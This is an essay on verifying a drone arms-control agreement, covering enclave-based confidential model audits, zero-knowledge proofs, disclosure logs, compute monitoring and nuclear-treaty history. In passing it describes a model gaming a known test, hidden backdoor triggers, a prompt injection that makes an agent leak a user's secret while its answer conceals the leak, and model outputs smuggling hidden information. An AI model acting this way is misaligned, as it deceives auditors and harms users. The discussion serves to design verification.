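In the protocol in *Attestable Audits* (2025), a developer and an auditor each send encrypted files to a protected machine, which runs the test and releases a single combined result. A version for the drones might work like this:

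1. The company gives the joint office a hash of the model, which fixes the version under test.
2. The inspectors collect 3,000 pictures that the company has never seen and give the company a hash of the set.
3. Both sides examine the test program and check that the machine is running it and nothing else.
4. Each side sends its encrypted file. The machine decrypts the files internally and checks both hashes.
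5. The model processes the pictures. The machine releases "pass" or "fail" and deletes the rest.
6. Inspectors pick drones from the depots, and the state's technicians calculate the hash of the model on each one. If it matches, the drone carries the tested model.

The last step can fail even when nobody has cheated, because companies often compress a model before loading it onto a small computer. Compression stores each weight less precisely, which changes the hash. In *Attestable Audits*, the protected machine can compress the model itself and sign a statement linking the two hashes. Testing the exact file that the drones carry would be simpler. Neither approach shows that a drone has no second model.

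The test pictures have to stay secret because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns, a developer who knew the test could train a model to behave safely only on that test. But if inspectors could choose the pictures freely, they could learn a weakness from a single "fail". The parties should therefore agree on the mix of pictures beforehand and let the joint office draw them at random from a large collection. This would improve filterability, because the company would know exactly what question the result answers.

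Each new version of the model would need a new test with fresh pictures. If the company retrained the model every week, that would mean 52 tests a year.

### What a pass leaves open

A model that wrongly marked 0.1% of people as targets would have only about a 5% chance of classifying 3,000 random pictures of people without a mistake. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. But a drone that examines ten pictures a second will process 18,000 in half an hour. If every picture showed a person, an error rate of 0.05% would still produce about nine mistakes.

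The result also applies only to pictures like those in the collection. If the collection contains no snow, the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform in winter. The test would probably also miss a hidden trigger, such as a painted symbol that changes the model's answer. If the symbol appeared in one picture in a million, a random set of 3,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of including it.

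A developer can cheat much more easily if it knows the test data before committing to a model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a developer could produce a model that passes with over 99% accuracy on the test data but scores under 30% on fresh samples of the same kind. This was possible even though the cryptography worked as intended and the developer didn't switch models after the test. Six of the nine published certification methods reviewed in the paper were at least partly vulnerable.

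They recommend test data that are independent of both the model and its training data, and they prove that a passing result on such data will also hold on new data from the same source, within a small error. For the drones, this means the company must finalize its model before it can learn anything about the test pictures, and inspectors can't reuse pictures the company has seen. A war may still produce scenes unlike any in the collection.

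### Trusting a secure enclave

The test machine would need a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs a program, hides its data, and can attest which program ran. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a signing key. When the enclave starts, it creates a temporary key to encrypt everything it holds in memory, so the owner of the building can't read it.

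The enclave hashes each layer of software as the layer loads, then signs the hashes. Inspectors can build the same software from its public source code, compare the hashes and check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. They send their pictures only if both checks pass.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using secret prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The prompts covered subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and no model had processed them before. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers without receiving the model or showing Google the prompts. Enclaves of this type slow computation by less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing.

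The pilot is a working prototype whose compromises are reasonable between organisations that want to cooperate, but rival states couldn't rely on it as it stands. Google owned the model, hosted the machine and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. AVERI couldn't inspect some of Google's code, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the exact build of the operating system.

Using enclaves in arms control requires both sides to trust the chip. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which make the best-known processors with enclaves, are all American. A rival of the United States would have to believe that no American agency could obtain the chips' secrets, and inspectors would have the same worry about a chip made by the inspected state. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture is sufficient against a highly capable adversary.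 Nuclear inspectors could take apart a spare information barrier to check it, but a modern processor has billions of transistors, which makes the same check much harder.

### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company could run the vision model on its own computers and prove that the model it had committed to earlier gave a certain answer for a certain picture. The inspectors could check the proof on their own computers, so neither side would need to trust the other's hardware.

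*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main steps. The company first makes a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, a commitment fixes the data without revealing it, but the company can later prove facts about parts of it. The company also commits to many of the intermediate results.

A neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so much of the proof consists of claims that a very long sum equals a certain number. A method called sumcheck verifies a sum of 2<sup>*n*</sup> terms in *n* short rounds, so about a billion terms take 30 rounds. In each round, the inspectors send a random number and the company replies with a simple formula. If the original claim was false, the replies will almost certainly be inconsistent. For operations other than multiplying and adding, the company proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table. Random masks hide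 the actual values.

The inspectors still have to trust the mathematics and the software that translates the model into equations. A mistake in the translation could produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Unlike enclaves, these proofs also reveal the test pictures to the company, because it runs the model. The inspectors would therefore need new pictures for every test.

### What a proof costs

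All the systems below have working software, but producing a proof takes far longer than running the model. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) proved outputs of a standard set of models, including the image classifier ResNet-50 and the object detector RetinaNet. *zkComposer* (2026) speeds up proofs by splitting them into parts that run in parallel. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) proved the output of a tiny language model on a laptop. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a language model performs on text chosen by an auditor, but its reported times cover only some of the operations.

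| System | Model | Weights | Machine | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | Server, 64 threads | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Chen and colleagues | RetinaNet | 34 million | Server, 64 threads | 14 hours 44 minutes |
| *zkComposer* | VGG16, an image classifier | | Server, 192 cores | 21 seconds |
| *Jolt Atlas* | Small language model | 0.25 million | Laptop | 14 seconds |
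| *zkLLMPoT* | Language models | 125 million to 13 billion | One graphics processor | 16 to 131 seconds |

Armies rarely publish the size of the models their drones carry. The hypothetical drone's model has 50 million weights, while YOLO11n, a small vision model that can run on a Raspberry Pi, has about 2.6 million. Researchers have produced proofs for models much larger than either.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how long a proof takes, however. RetinaNet has only a third more weights than ResNet-50, but its proof took more than eight times as long, largely because its pictures had almost 13 times as many pixels. Chen and colleagues also proved one step of a language model with 7 billion weights in 44 minutes, less than half the time ResNet-50 took. A vision model applies the same weights repeatedly across a picture, and the proof has to cover each use.

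At the speeds Chen and colleagues measured, proving the results for 3,000 pictures would take one server about seven months with ResNet-50 and five years with RetinaNet. At *zkComposer*'s speed it would take about 17 hours, though this comparison may overstate the newer system's advantage because smaller pictures are much quicker to prove. An enclave that processed ten pictures a second would finish in five minutes.

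Proofs are getting faster to produce. *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time per weight and per token (a piece of a word) 40 to 64 times shorter than that of a 2024 system, partly because it used a faster graphics processor. *Sable* doesn't yet hide the weights, so the drone company couldn't use it, but it cites another new system, FlashProve, that hides them with a similar proving time.

Proving how a company trained a model is much harder. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of additional training for a large language model takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Training the drone's vision model takes about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, which an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, could do in about three days at 40% of its top speed. At the same ratio, proving that training would take about eight years.

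For now, zero-knowledge proofs seem most useful after a disputed attack. If a drone hits a bus, the sealed attack record may contain the picture its vision model processed. The company could prove that the declared model labels the bus in that picture as an armoured vehicle. This would take at most a few hours of computing if the proof were as fast as the one for ResNet-50, and the inspectors would learn about only one of the model's mistakes.

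### When the check needs a person's judgement

Suppose the company claims that no civilian is labeled as a target in any of its 200,000 military images. A computer can check a multiplication, but it may take a person to decide whether a blurred figure is a soldier or a farmer, and that person would have to look at images the company wants to keep secret.

Some checks depend on an outside source, such as a person's judgement or a laboratory measurement. Earlier research had shown that inspectors can't always verify the results of these checks much faster than by doing the whole check themselves. In October 2026, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that even if inspectors accept slow verification, no method can verify every such check while keeping the underlying data secret.

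To see why, imagine an enormous table of random 0s and 1s in which each row has a secret label. The company claims to know the label of a row that contains only zeros. With 100 columns, a given row has a one in 2<sup>100</sup> chance of being all zeros, so nobody could find one by searching. The inspectors have to look at the row, or a company that knew of no such row could fool them. But they can't look it up without its label, which the company is keeping secret.

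The theorem assumes that the outside source gives random answers with no pattern, a standard assumption in cryptography called the random oracle model. The theorem holds even if both sides can compute for much longer than the check takes, and even if inspectors may learn only part of the secret. Human judgements have patterns, so some treaty checks may still be possible in private. The theorem doesn't affect proofs of a neural network's output, because these need no outside judgement.

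Chiesa and colleagues showed that the problem can be avoided if the outside source digitally signs its answers. Every such check can then be quick and zero-knowledge, assuming only a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. For the drones, an officer trusted by both sides could examine the images and sign a judgement on each. The company would then prove that it held a satisfactory signed judgement for every image in the declared set.

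This is a mathematical result, not a working inspection system. The officer would still have to see all the images, which would take about seven working weeks at five seconds each. Both sides would also have to trust the officer to judge honestly and protect the signing key.

### A log of what leaves the enclave

If the model fails a confidential test, the company will want to know why, but the inspectors won't want to reveal their test pictures. Explaining the failure may require releasing some information from the enclave. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called CORDE that makes such disclosures open to review. CORDE keeps data inside by default. Before releasing any data, it records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the affected user can read.

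The log runs in a separate enclave, and users can check that it is the same log the first enclave writes to. If someone alters or deletes an entry, users get an error message.

Shiina and colleagues built a working prototype for AI services on Microsoft's cloud. In a demonstration, a malicious web page tricked an AI agent into sending a user's secret to an outsider. The agent's answer didn't mention the leak, but the log recorded exactly what the agent had sent. Recording disclosures made the agent's tasks take about 0.5% longer.

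CORDE would need changes before a treaty could use it, because it tracks each user's data separately, while the drone test combines the company's model with the inspectors' pictures. It also doesn't stop an improper disclosure if somebody has logged it. Shiina and colleagues assume that a service's operator will avoid leaks that users could discover, because it wants to keep their trust. A state that had just obtained a rival's vision model might care much less about keeping trust. The parties should therefore keep the fixed "pass" or "fail" and use the log for exceptions, such as a report on why a test failed. They would still have to trust the enclave's hardware, and CORDE doesn't cover leaks through timing.

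### When monitoring a computing cluster helps

All these methods work only on models the company has declared. Monitoring a computing cluster, a large group of chips that work together, might reveal that the company is developing an undeclared model. But this monitoring, like limits on computing, would miss the drone's vision model, which one A100 chip can train in three days.

Monitoring makes more sense for larger projects. Suppose training the state's 500 cooperating drones in simulation takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A thousand A100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about three months. A language model for military planning trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need 25,000 A100s running at the same speed for about a year. Unlike a drone's vision model, a planning system might also run in a data centre after training, which would give inspectors more time to notice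 it.

Even then, monitoring helps only if the agreement limits such work and either the state has declared the cluster or other governments can find it. A large amount of computing also doesn't reveal its purpose. The same chips could be training a weather model, so inspectors would need to compare their measurements with the operator's declaration.

### Recording a cluster's traffic

Cankaya and colleagues' design from June 2026 would provide some of that evidence. A gateway device on the cables into and out of a data centre would hash all the data passing through. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick some hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data against the declared work.

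In this design, simple optical parts split the light in the fibres so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends but can't change it. This avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust. If an operator misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

Nobody has built the hardware, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in only a few months. The device would record what enters and leaves, but wouldn't directly show what the chips are doing. Inspectors would also have to check that the data centre had no other connections. The largest remaining gap is that the AI's own answers could carry hidden information. This is a serious limitation for weapons because the drone's finished vision model is only 50 megabytes.

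### Measuring a cluster's electricity

A meter on the power supply would reveal even less about the software and might be easier for a company to accept. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared computing such a meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times as much as the machine could have done at full speed in the declared type of calculation. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work, it fell to 0.059 times that amount.

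Power is an imprecise measure because different operations use different amounts of energy. Among the operations that Kimpson and colleagues measured on the A100, energy use varied by a factor of about 25. The figure of 1.16 is a cautious upper limit because it assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheater at once. However, they also found that a cheater could hide at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity.

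Kimpson and colleagues took these measurements in a laboratory, using the chip's own energy counter instead of an outside meter. They didn't test a monitoring system or a whole data centre. Their calculation also assumes that the meter is perfect and that inspectors can confirm by other means that the declared work ran.

If the best result held for a cluster of 10,000 A100s, the undetected capacity could still train the drone's vision model every three minutes, but it would take about 17 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

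## Testing a protocol and deciding how much doubt to accept

Power meters, enclaves and depot inspections all leave some doubt, so before governments sign an agreement on the drones, they have to decide how much doubt they can accept. They can measure some of it in advance by testing the protocol on volunteers.

### What Nitze's standard would require

According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, Nitze told senators during the hearings on the 1987 missile treaty that his standard was timely detection of any militarily significant violation. To apply that standard to the drones, somebody has to judge how large a violation would matter, how soon inspectors would find it, and what the other side would do next.

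Suppose a neighbouring state keeps 600 armoured vehicles near the border and couldn't defend itself if it lost 200 of them in one night. If 40% of autonomous drones each destroy a vehicle, 500 would be enough, so the significant number is a tenth of a fleet of 5,000 drones. Inspectors who examine 29 random drones a month would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 500 at their next visit. That visit could be 30 days away and take two days. If the neighbour then needs 14 days to spread out its vehicles, hang nets and bring up guns, up to 46 days could pass before it is ready.

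The protocol would therefore meet Nitze's standard if the state converted 500 drones and kept them ready for two months, but not if it converted them the evening before an attack, because 50 technicians who each need half an hour per drone would finish in five hours.

A few more inspections wouldn't close a gap between five hours and 46 days. Making conversion slower would help, for example by storing the explosive charges at a separate, monitored site. The neighbour could also prepare its response in advance. If it kept its vehicles dispersed and under nets all year, 500 drones might no longer be a significant number.

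American officials used similar reasoning about New START in 2010. The Senate's foreign relations committee admitted it would be hard to know exactly how many deployed warheads Russia had, but still judged the treaty effectively verifiable. Much of the assurance came from America's submarines rather than from inspectors. The defence secretary had told the committee that extra Russian warheads would barely affect America's ability to retaliate, because its submarines at sea would survive.

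Sometimes there is no good response to a violation. The committee noted that when the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States could do little except publicise the evidence and prepare for possible attacks.

### Deterrence and confidence

Verification can also aim to deter cheating. The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on a 1979 missile agreement, defined adequate verification as a chance of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation. The Senate committee criticised Nitze's definition for leaving out deterrence. It thought ten clean inspections a year could, within a few years, give confidence that Russia wasn't cheating significantly, unless Russia became "desperate or profoundly foolish".

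Deterrence can work against violations that are too small to matter militarily. If the invented state altered only 50 drones, each monthly sample would have about a 25% chance of including one, and a year of samples about a 97% chance. A government that depends on foreign trade might not take that risk. Hafemeister notes in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that James Baker, then US secretary of state, added a similar aim to Nitze's standard in 1992. Baker wanted verification to detect patterns of marginal violations as well as dangerous ones. But monthly sampling won't deter a government that is about to attack.

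Building confidence is a more modest aim. Thielmann (2010) argues in *New START Verification* that verification can reduce military planners' worst-case estimates and so lower defence spending. In 1989, for example, American scientists visited a Soviet laser site and concluded that the Reagan administration had vastly exaggerated what the lasers could do. A neighbour that sees 29 drones work as declared every month might likewise stop planning for 5,000 autonomous ones. That would be a benefit, but confidence is hard to measure and a patient cheat could exploit it.

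For the drones, the agreement should promise to meet Nitze's standard only for violations that last for weeks. If it also promised this for an overnight conversion, opponents could easily discredit it.

### Three inspections or seven

The best-known argument about how much verification is enough concerned a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven on-site inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets said they might accept two or three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*.

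Dean (1963), the American negotiator, explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that the United States had once wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists estimated that there were no more than 60 such events a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists expected more events, so the United States wanted up to 20 inspections. Dean later told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that better instruments and other improvements could reduce the number to eight or ten.

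Scientists could estimate the number of events, but the choice to inspect one in five didn't follow from seismology. Suppose five of 100 unidentified events in a year were secret tests. If inspectors picked events at random, three inspections would have about a 14% chance of including a test, seven about 31% and twenty about 68%. Inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious events, but even twenty inspections would leave some doubt. Daley calls both three and seven political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

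A misunderstanding made the dispute worse. Dean and Kuznetsov had talked without an interpreter, and the Soviet side apparently concluded that the United States would accept two to four inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Kennedy accepting this supposed offer. Kennedy replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten.

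Each leader also had opponents at home. Goodby, who worked on the negotiations, recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that Kennedy believed the Senate would never approve so few inspections after the government had asked for twenty. Goodby agrees. Khrushchev had accepted inspections at some risk to his standing with the Soviet military. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

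In January 1963 the American and British delegations tried to discuss how inspections would work, hoping that better inspections would allow fewer of them. The Soviet delegation would discuss only the number. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections if the two sides could agree on the arrangements, but they never agreed. In July Khrushchev withdrew the offer of two or three. The treaty that followed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

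Dean argued that with only two or three inspections for twelve months, the United States would really have just one, because it could never risk having none left. A quota of two short-notice visits a year for the drones has the same problem, since a cautious state would save the second for an emergency. In 1963 neutral countries suggested a larger number of inspections spread over a longer period. Ten visits over five years would give each party more freedom to use one early.

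### How a doubt becomes a demand

In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher examines the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. She finds that the dominant assumptions about verification in American policy shaped domestic debate in ways that made stable agreements harder to reach. Daley concludes from this that better instruments can't settle what counts as adequate verification, because people still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate.

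For example, a state could try to conceal a nuclear test by exploding the bomb inside a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. It would need suitable rock, a huge excavation and some way to hide the work. Opponents of a test ban could assume that all of this was easy and call the treaty unverifiable, while supporters could stress how difficult it was and what would happen to a state that was caught.

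The same thing could happen with the drones. A general in the neighbouring state correctly points out that an X-ray might miss a very thin wire around the arming board, and asks inspectors to dismantle every drone. The invented state refuses because that would reveal too much, and the general presents the refusal as evidence of cheating. The doubt was reasonable, but nobody has asked how likely inspectors are to miss the wire or how many drones a cheater could rewire.

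Disputed science can lead to a false accusation. A 1974 treaty limited the size of underground nuclear tests, and in 1987 the Reagan administration charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls that six government bodies had split three to three over the charge. The dispute concerned a correction for the different geology of the Soviet and American test sites, and the value the government used was much too low. After measurements at the Soviet site in 1988, the United States withdrew the charge in 1990.

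Hafemeister believes officials politicised the process to resist Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. He had taken a side in the argument, but Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) also conclude in *The politics of verification* that the 1980s negotiations showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends. They add that the negotiations produced new verification procedures and changed attitudes to Soviet compliance.

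Arguments about verification are often really disagreements about military doctrine, as a study by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed in the 1980s. People who thought small military advantages mattered little asked for "adequate" verification, while those who valued even a marginal lead wanted "effective" verification. Improving the X-ray will not win the general's support if the general believes the drones should attack without approval.

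### When the doubters are right

Some doubts expose real defects, even if raising them might seem obstructive. The 1987 missile treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23 missiles. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying SS-23s of its own, and the United States learned that three Eastern European countries had 72 of them, none of which the Soviet Union had declared. Hafemeister writes that American negotiators hadn't asked about missiles shared with allies, partly because they didn't want to discuss those that the United States shared with West Germany.

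The drone agreement could have the same gap. If the invented state lends 600 drones to an ally that hasn't joined, inspectors could examine every depot at home and find nothing wrong. In an older example from Thielmann, the naval treaties between the world wars limited warship tonnage but provided no reliable way to check it, and Japan and Germany built ships well over the limit.

Complaints about the early nuclear inspections, which missed secret sites, also pointed to a real defect. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest systems that followed, but if negotiators had dismissed every complaint as political, they would have kept the old faults.

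A useful way to judge a doubt is to ask the person who raises it what test result would settle it. The general could require inspectors to find at least nine of every ten hidden wires. Engineers could then hide wires in some drones and count how many the inspectors find. If the general rejects every possible test, he or she probably objects to the agreement itself.

Daley proposes similar rules for testing doubts. The parties would agree beforehand on what a cheater can do, disclose who funds the work, have independent teams repeat it and publish the range of uncertainty. A panel that both sides trust would handle the most sensitive tests and publish its conclusions without details that would help someone cheat. Daley accepts that the panel's findings won't reassure the parties if they don't trust it.

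### A trial programme for the drones

The programme below follows from those rules, but its details are invented for the example.

The first trials don't need weapons. A company that makes survey drones could fit 300 of them with arming boards that switch on a lamp instead of connecting an explosive charge. Two universities could volunteer their vision laboratories and use harmless pictures in place of the military images. The hosts would use managed access to protect their real secrets, as in the rehearsals at chemical plants.

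Before each visit, a small control group would decide whether to plant violations. It might solder a wire around some arming boards, change the code on others, hide 20 undeclared drones in a shed, copy the pictures to a student's laptop or edit an attack record. It would plant nothing before about half the visits, because inspectors who know there is something to find will keep looking until they accuse somebody. The group would publish a hash of its list of planted violations beforehand so that nobody could change the list unnoticed later.

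A separate team would receive everything the inspectors were allowed to keep and use it to try to answer 25 questions about the host's secrets. The host would write the questions in advance, such as which supplier makes the camera or which objects the vision model misses. Another team would try to answer the same questions using only public sources. Without that comparison, the organisers might blame the inspection for revealing information that was already public, for example in a sales brochure.

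Finally, inspectors from other countries would repeat the trials at different sites, using only the written protocol. If the first team found 28 of 30 planted violations and the second found 19, the protocol would depend too much on who carried it out.

Detection rates from tests in which volunteers play the cheats will probably be too optimistic, because a state with a budget and several years can hide a violation better than an engineer with a week to hide a wire. Paying the volunteers a prize for every violation that inspectors miss would help reduce this bias.

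### What to measure

The parties should agree on the pass marks before the first visit, so that nobody can raise them after seeing the results. The marks in this table are only illustrative.

| Measure | Definition | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of planted violations that inspectors report | At least 90% overall, with at least one find of each type |
| False accusations | Share of visits without planted violations that end in a reported violation | At most 5% |
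| Leakage | Questions the leak team answers correctly, minus those the public-sources team answers correctly | At most one of 20 ordinary secrets, and none of the five most useful to an enemy |
| Delay | Days from planting a violation to reporting it | At most 32 |
| Staff time | Hours worked by inspectors and hosts, including preparation | At most 400 for a depot visit |
| Research disruption | Working days each researcher loses, and days by which a paper or thesis is late | At most one day per visit, no paper more than 30 days late and no thesis late |

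The limit on delay comes from the drone calculation, which includes 30 days until the next visit and two days to examine the sample. The limit on staff time allows for five people spending two hours on each of 29 drones, plus 110 hours of preparation. These limits would change if the neighbour needed longer to respond or the inspected state had fewer technicians.

An unanswered question should not be enough to accuse a country of a violation. In 15 years under START, the treaty before New START, the two sides issued dozens of agreements and statements about compliance. A U.S. Senate committee thought most violations had more to do with avoiding costs than with plots to keep extra weapons. Inspectors who find a wrong serial number should therefore let the host explain it before they report a violation.

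It takes many trials to show that a protocol meets these targets. Inspectors would have to find 29 planted violations in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that their detection rate is at least 90%. If they missed one, they would have to find 45 out of 46. Showing with the same confidence that the false accusation rate is at most 5% would take 59 visits with no planted violation and no false accusations. A first round of 20 such visits would only rule out false accusation rates above about 14%, so it would mainly be useful for finding faults in the protocol.

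A protocol that does better on one measure can do worse on another. Examining more drones improves detection but takes more staff time, and reading more records may reveal more secrets. Trials could show ministers what each extra visit adds, which neither government had established when they argued over whether to allow three visits or seven. Ministers would still have to decide how much doubt to accept in order to save staff time and protect secrets.

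They should compare the remaining doubt with the doubt they would have without an agreement. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded America's nuclear forces, told the Senate that without New START, Russia's forces would face no limits and the United States would have no insight into them. The neighbouring state already has to guess how many of the 5,000 drones can attack by themselves. A protocol that misses one violation in ten could still leave that state much better informed.

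### Twenty years of preparation, and what AI could shorten

The nuclear test ban offers two models for technical work before a treaty. In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and designed a monitoring network within weeks. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Burr and Montford note that the experts' report was ambiguous about who would work at the posts and how the monitoring body would decide on an inspection. Governments spent much of the next five years arguing about both questions.

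The Group of Scientific Experts took much longer. It began work in Geneva in 1976 and organised three large international tests, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. In the first, countries mainly exchanged measurements taken from their seismic recordings. The second added the recordings themselves, and the third ran a prototype of a worldwide monitoring system. By the time states finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, scientists from rival countries had used much of its seismic system together. Daley sees this as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, but he notes that the group could rely on existing arms control institutions.

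The treaty still hasn't entered into force, and testing its verification procedures hasn't ended the political disputes. The United States recently accused China of a secret nuclear test, but the treaty's monitoring organisation said it had detected no matching event at the alleged time and place. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* argues that such disputes can harden bargaining positions.

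Daley thinks two decades is too long for AI and proposes short testing cycles that governments or independent groups could start on their own. Much of the work should go faster than it did for seismologists, who had to build stations and wait for earthquakes. An engineer can plant a software violation in minutes and test a revised arming board within weeks. Six-month cycles would allow four rounds during the Geneva experts' mandate for 2027 and 2028.

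AVERI has already tested one part of the protocol in a confidential pilot on a Google language model, but the pilot didn't involve a weapon, planted violations or a hostile inspector.

Other parts will remain slow. Inspectors need training and security clearance, and hosts need time to trust them. Preparations for the test ban continued long after 1996. The Federation of American Scientists described a month-long mock inspection in Jordan in 2014 as the largest up to that time. Researchers may not know for a year whether a visit delayed a thesis. Leakage takes longest to measure, because software may eventually extract secrets from records that seem harmless today. The organisers should keep the evidence from the first trials, with the hosts' permission, and give it to a new leak team every year.
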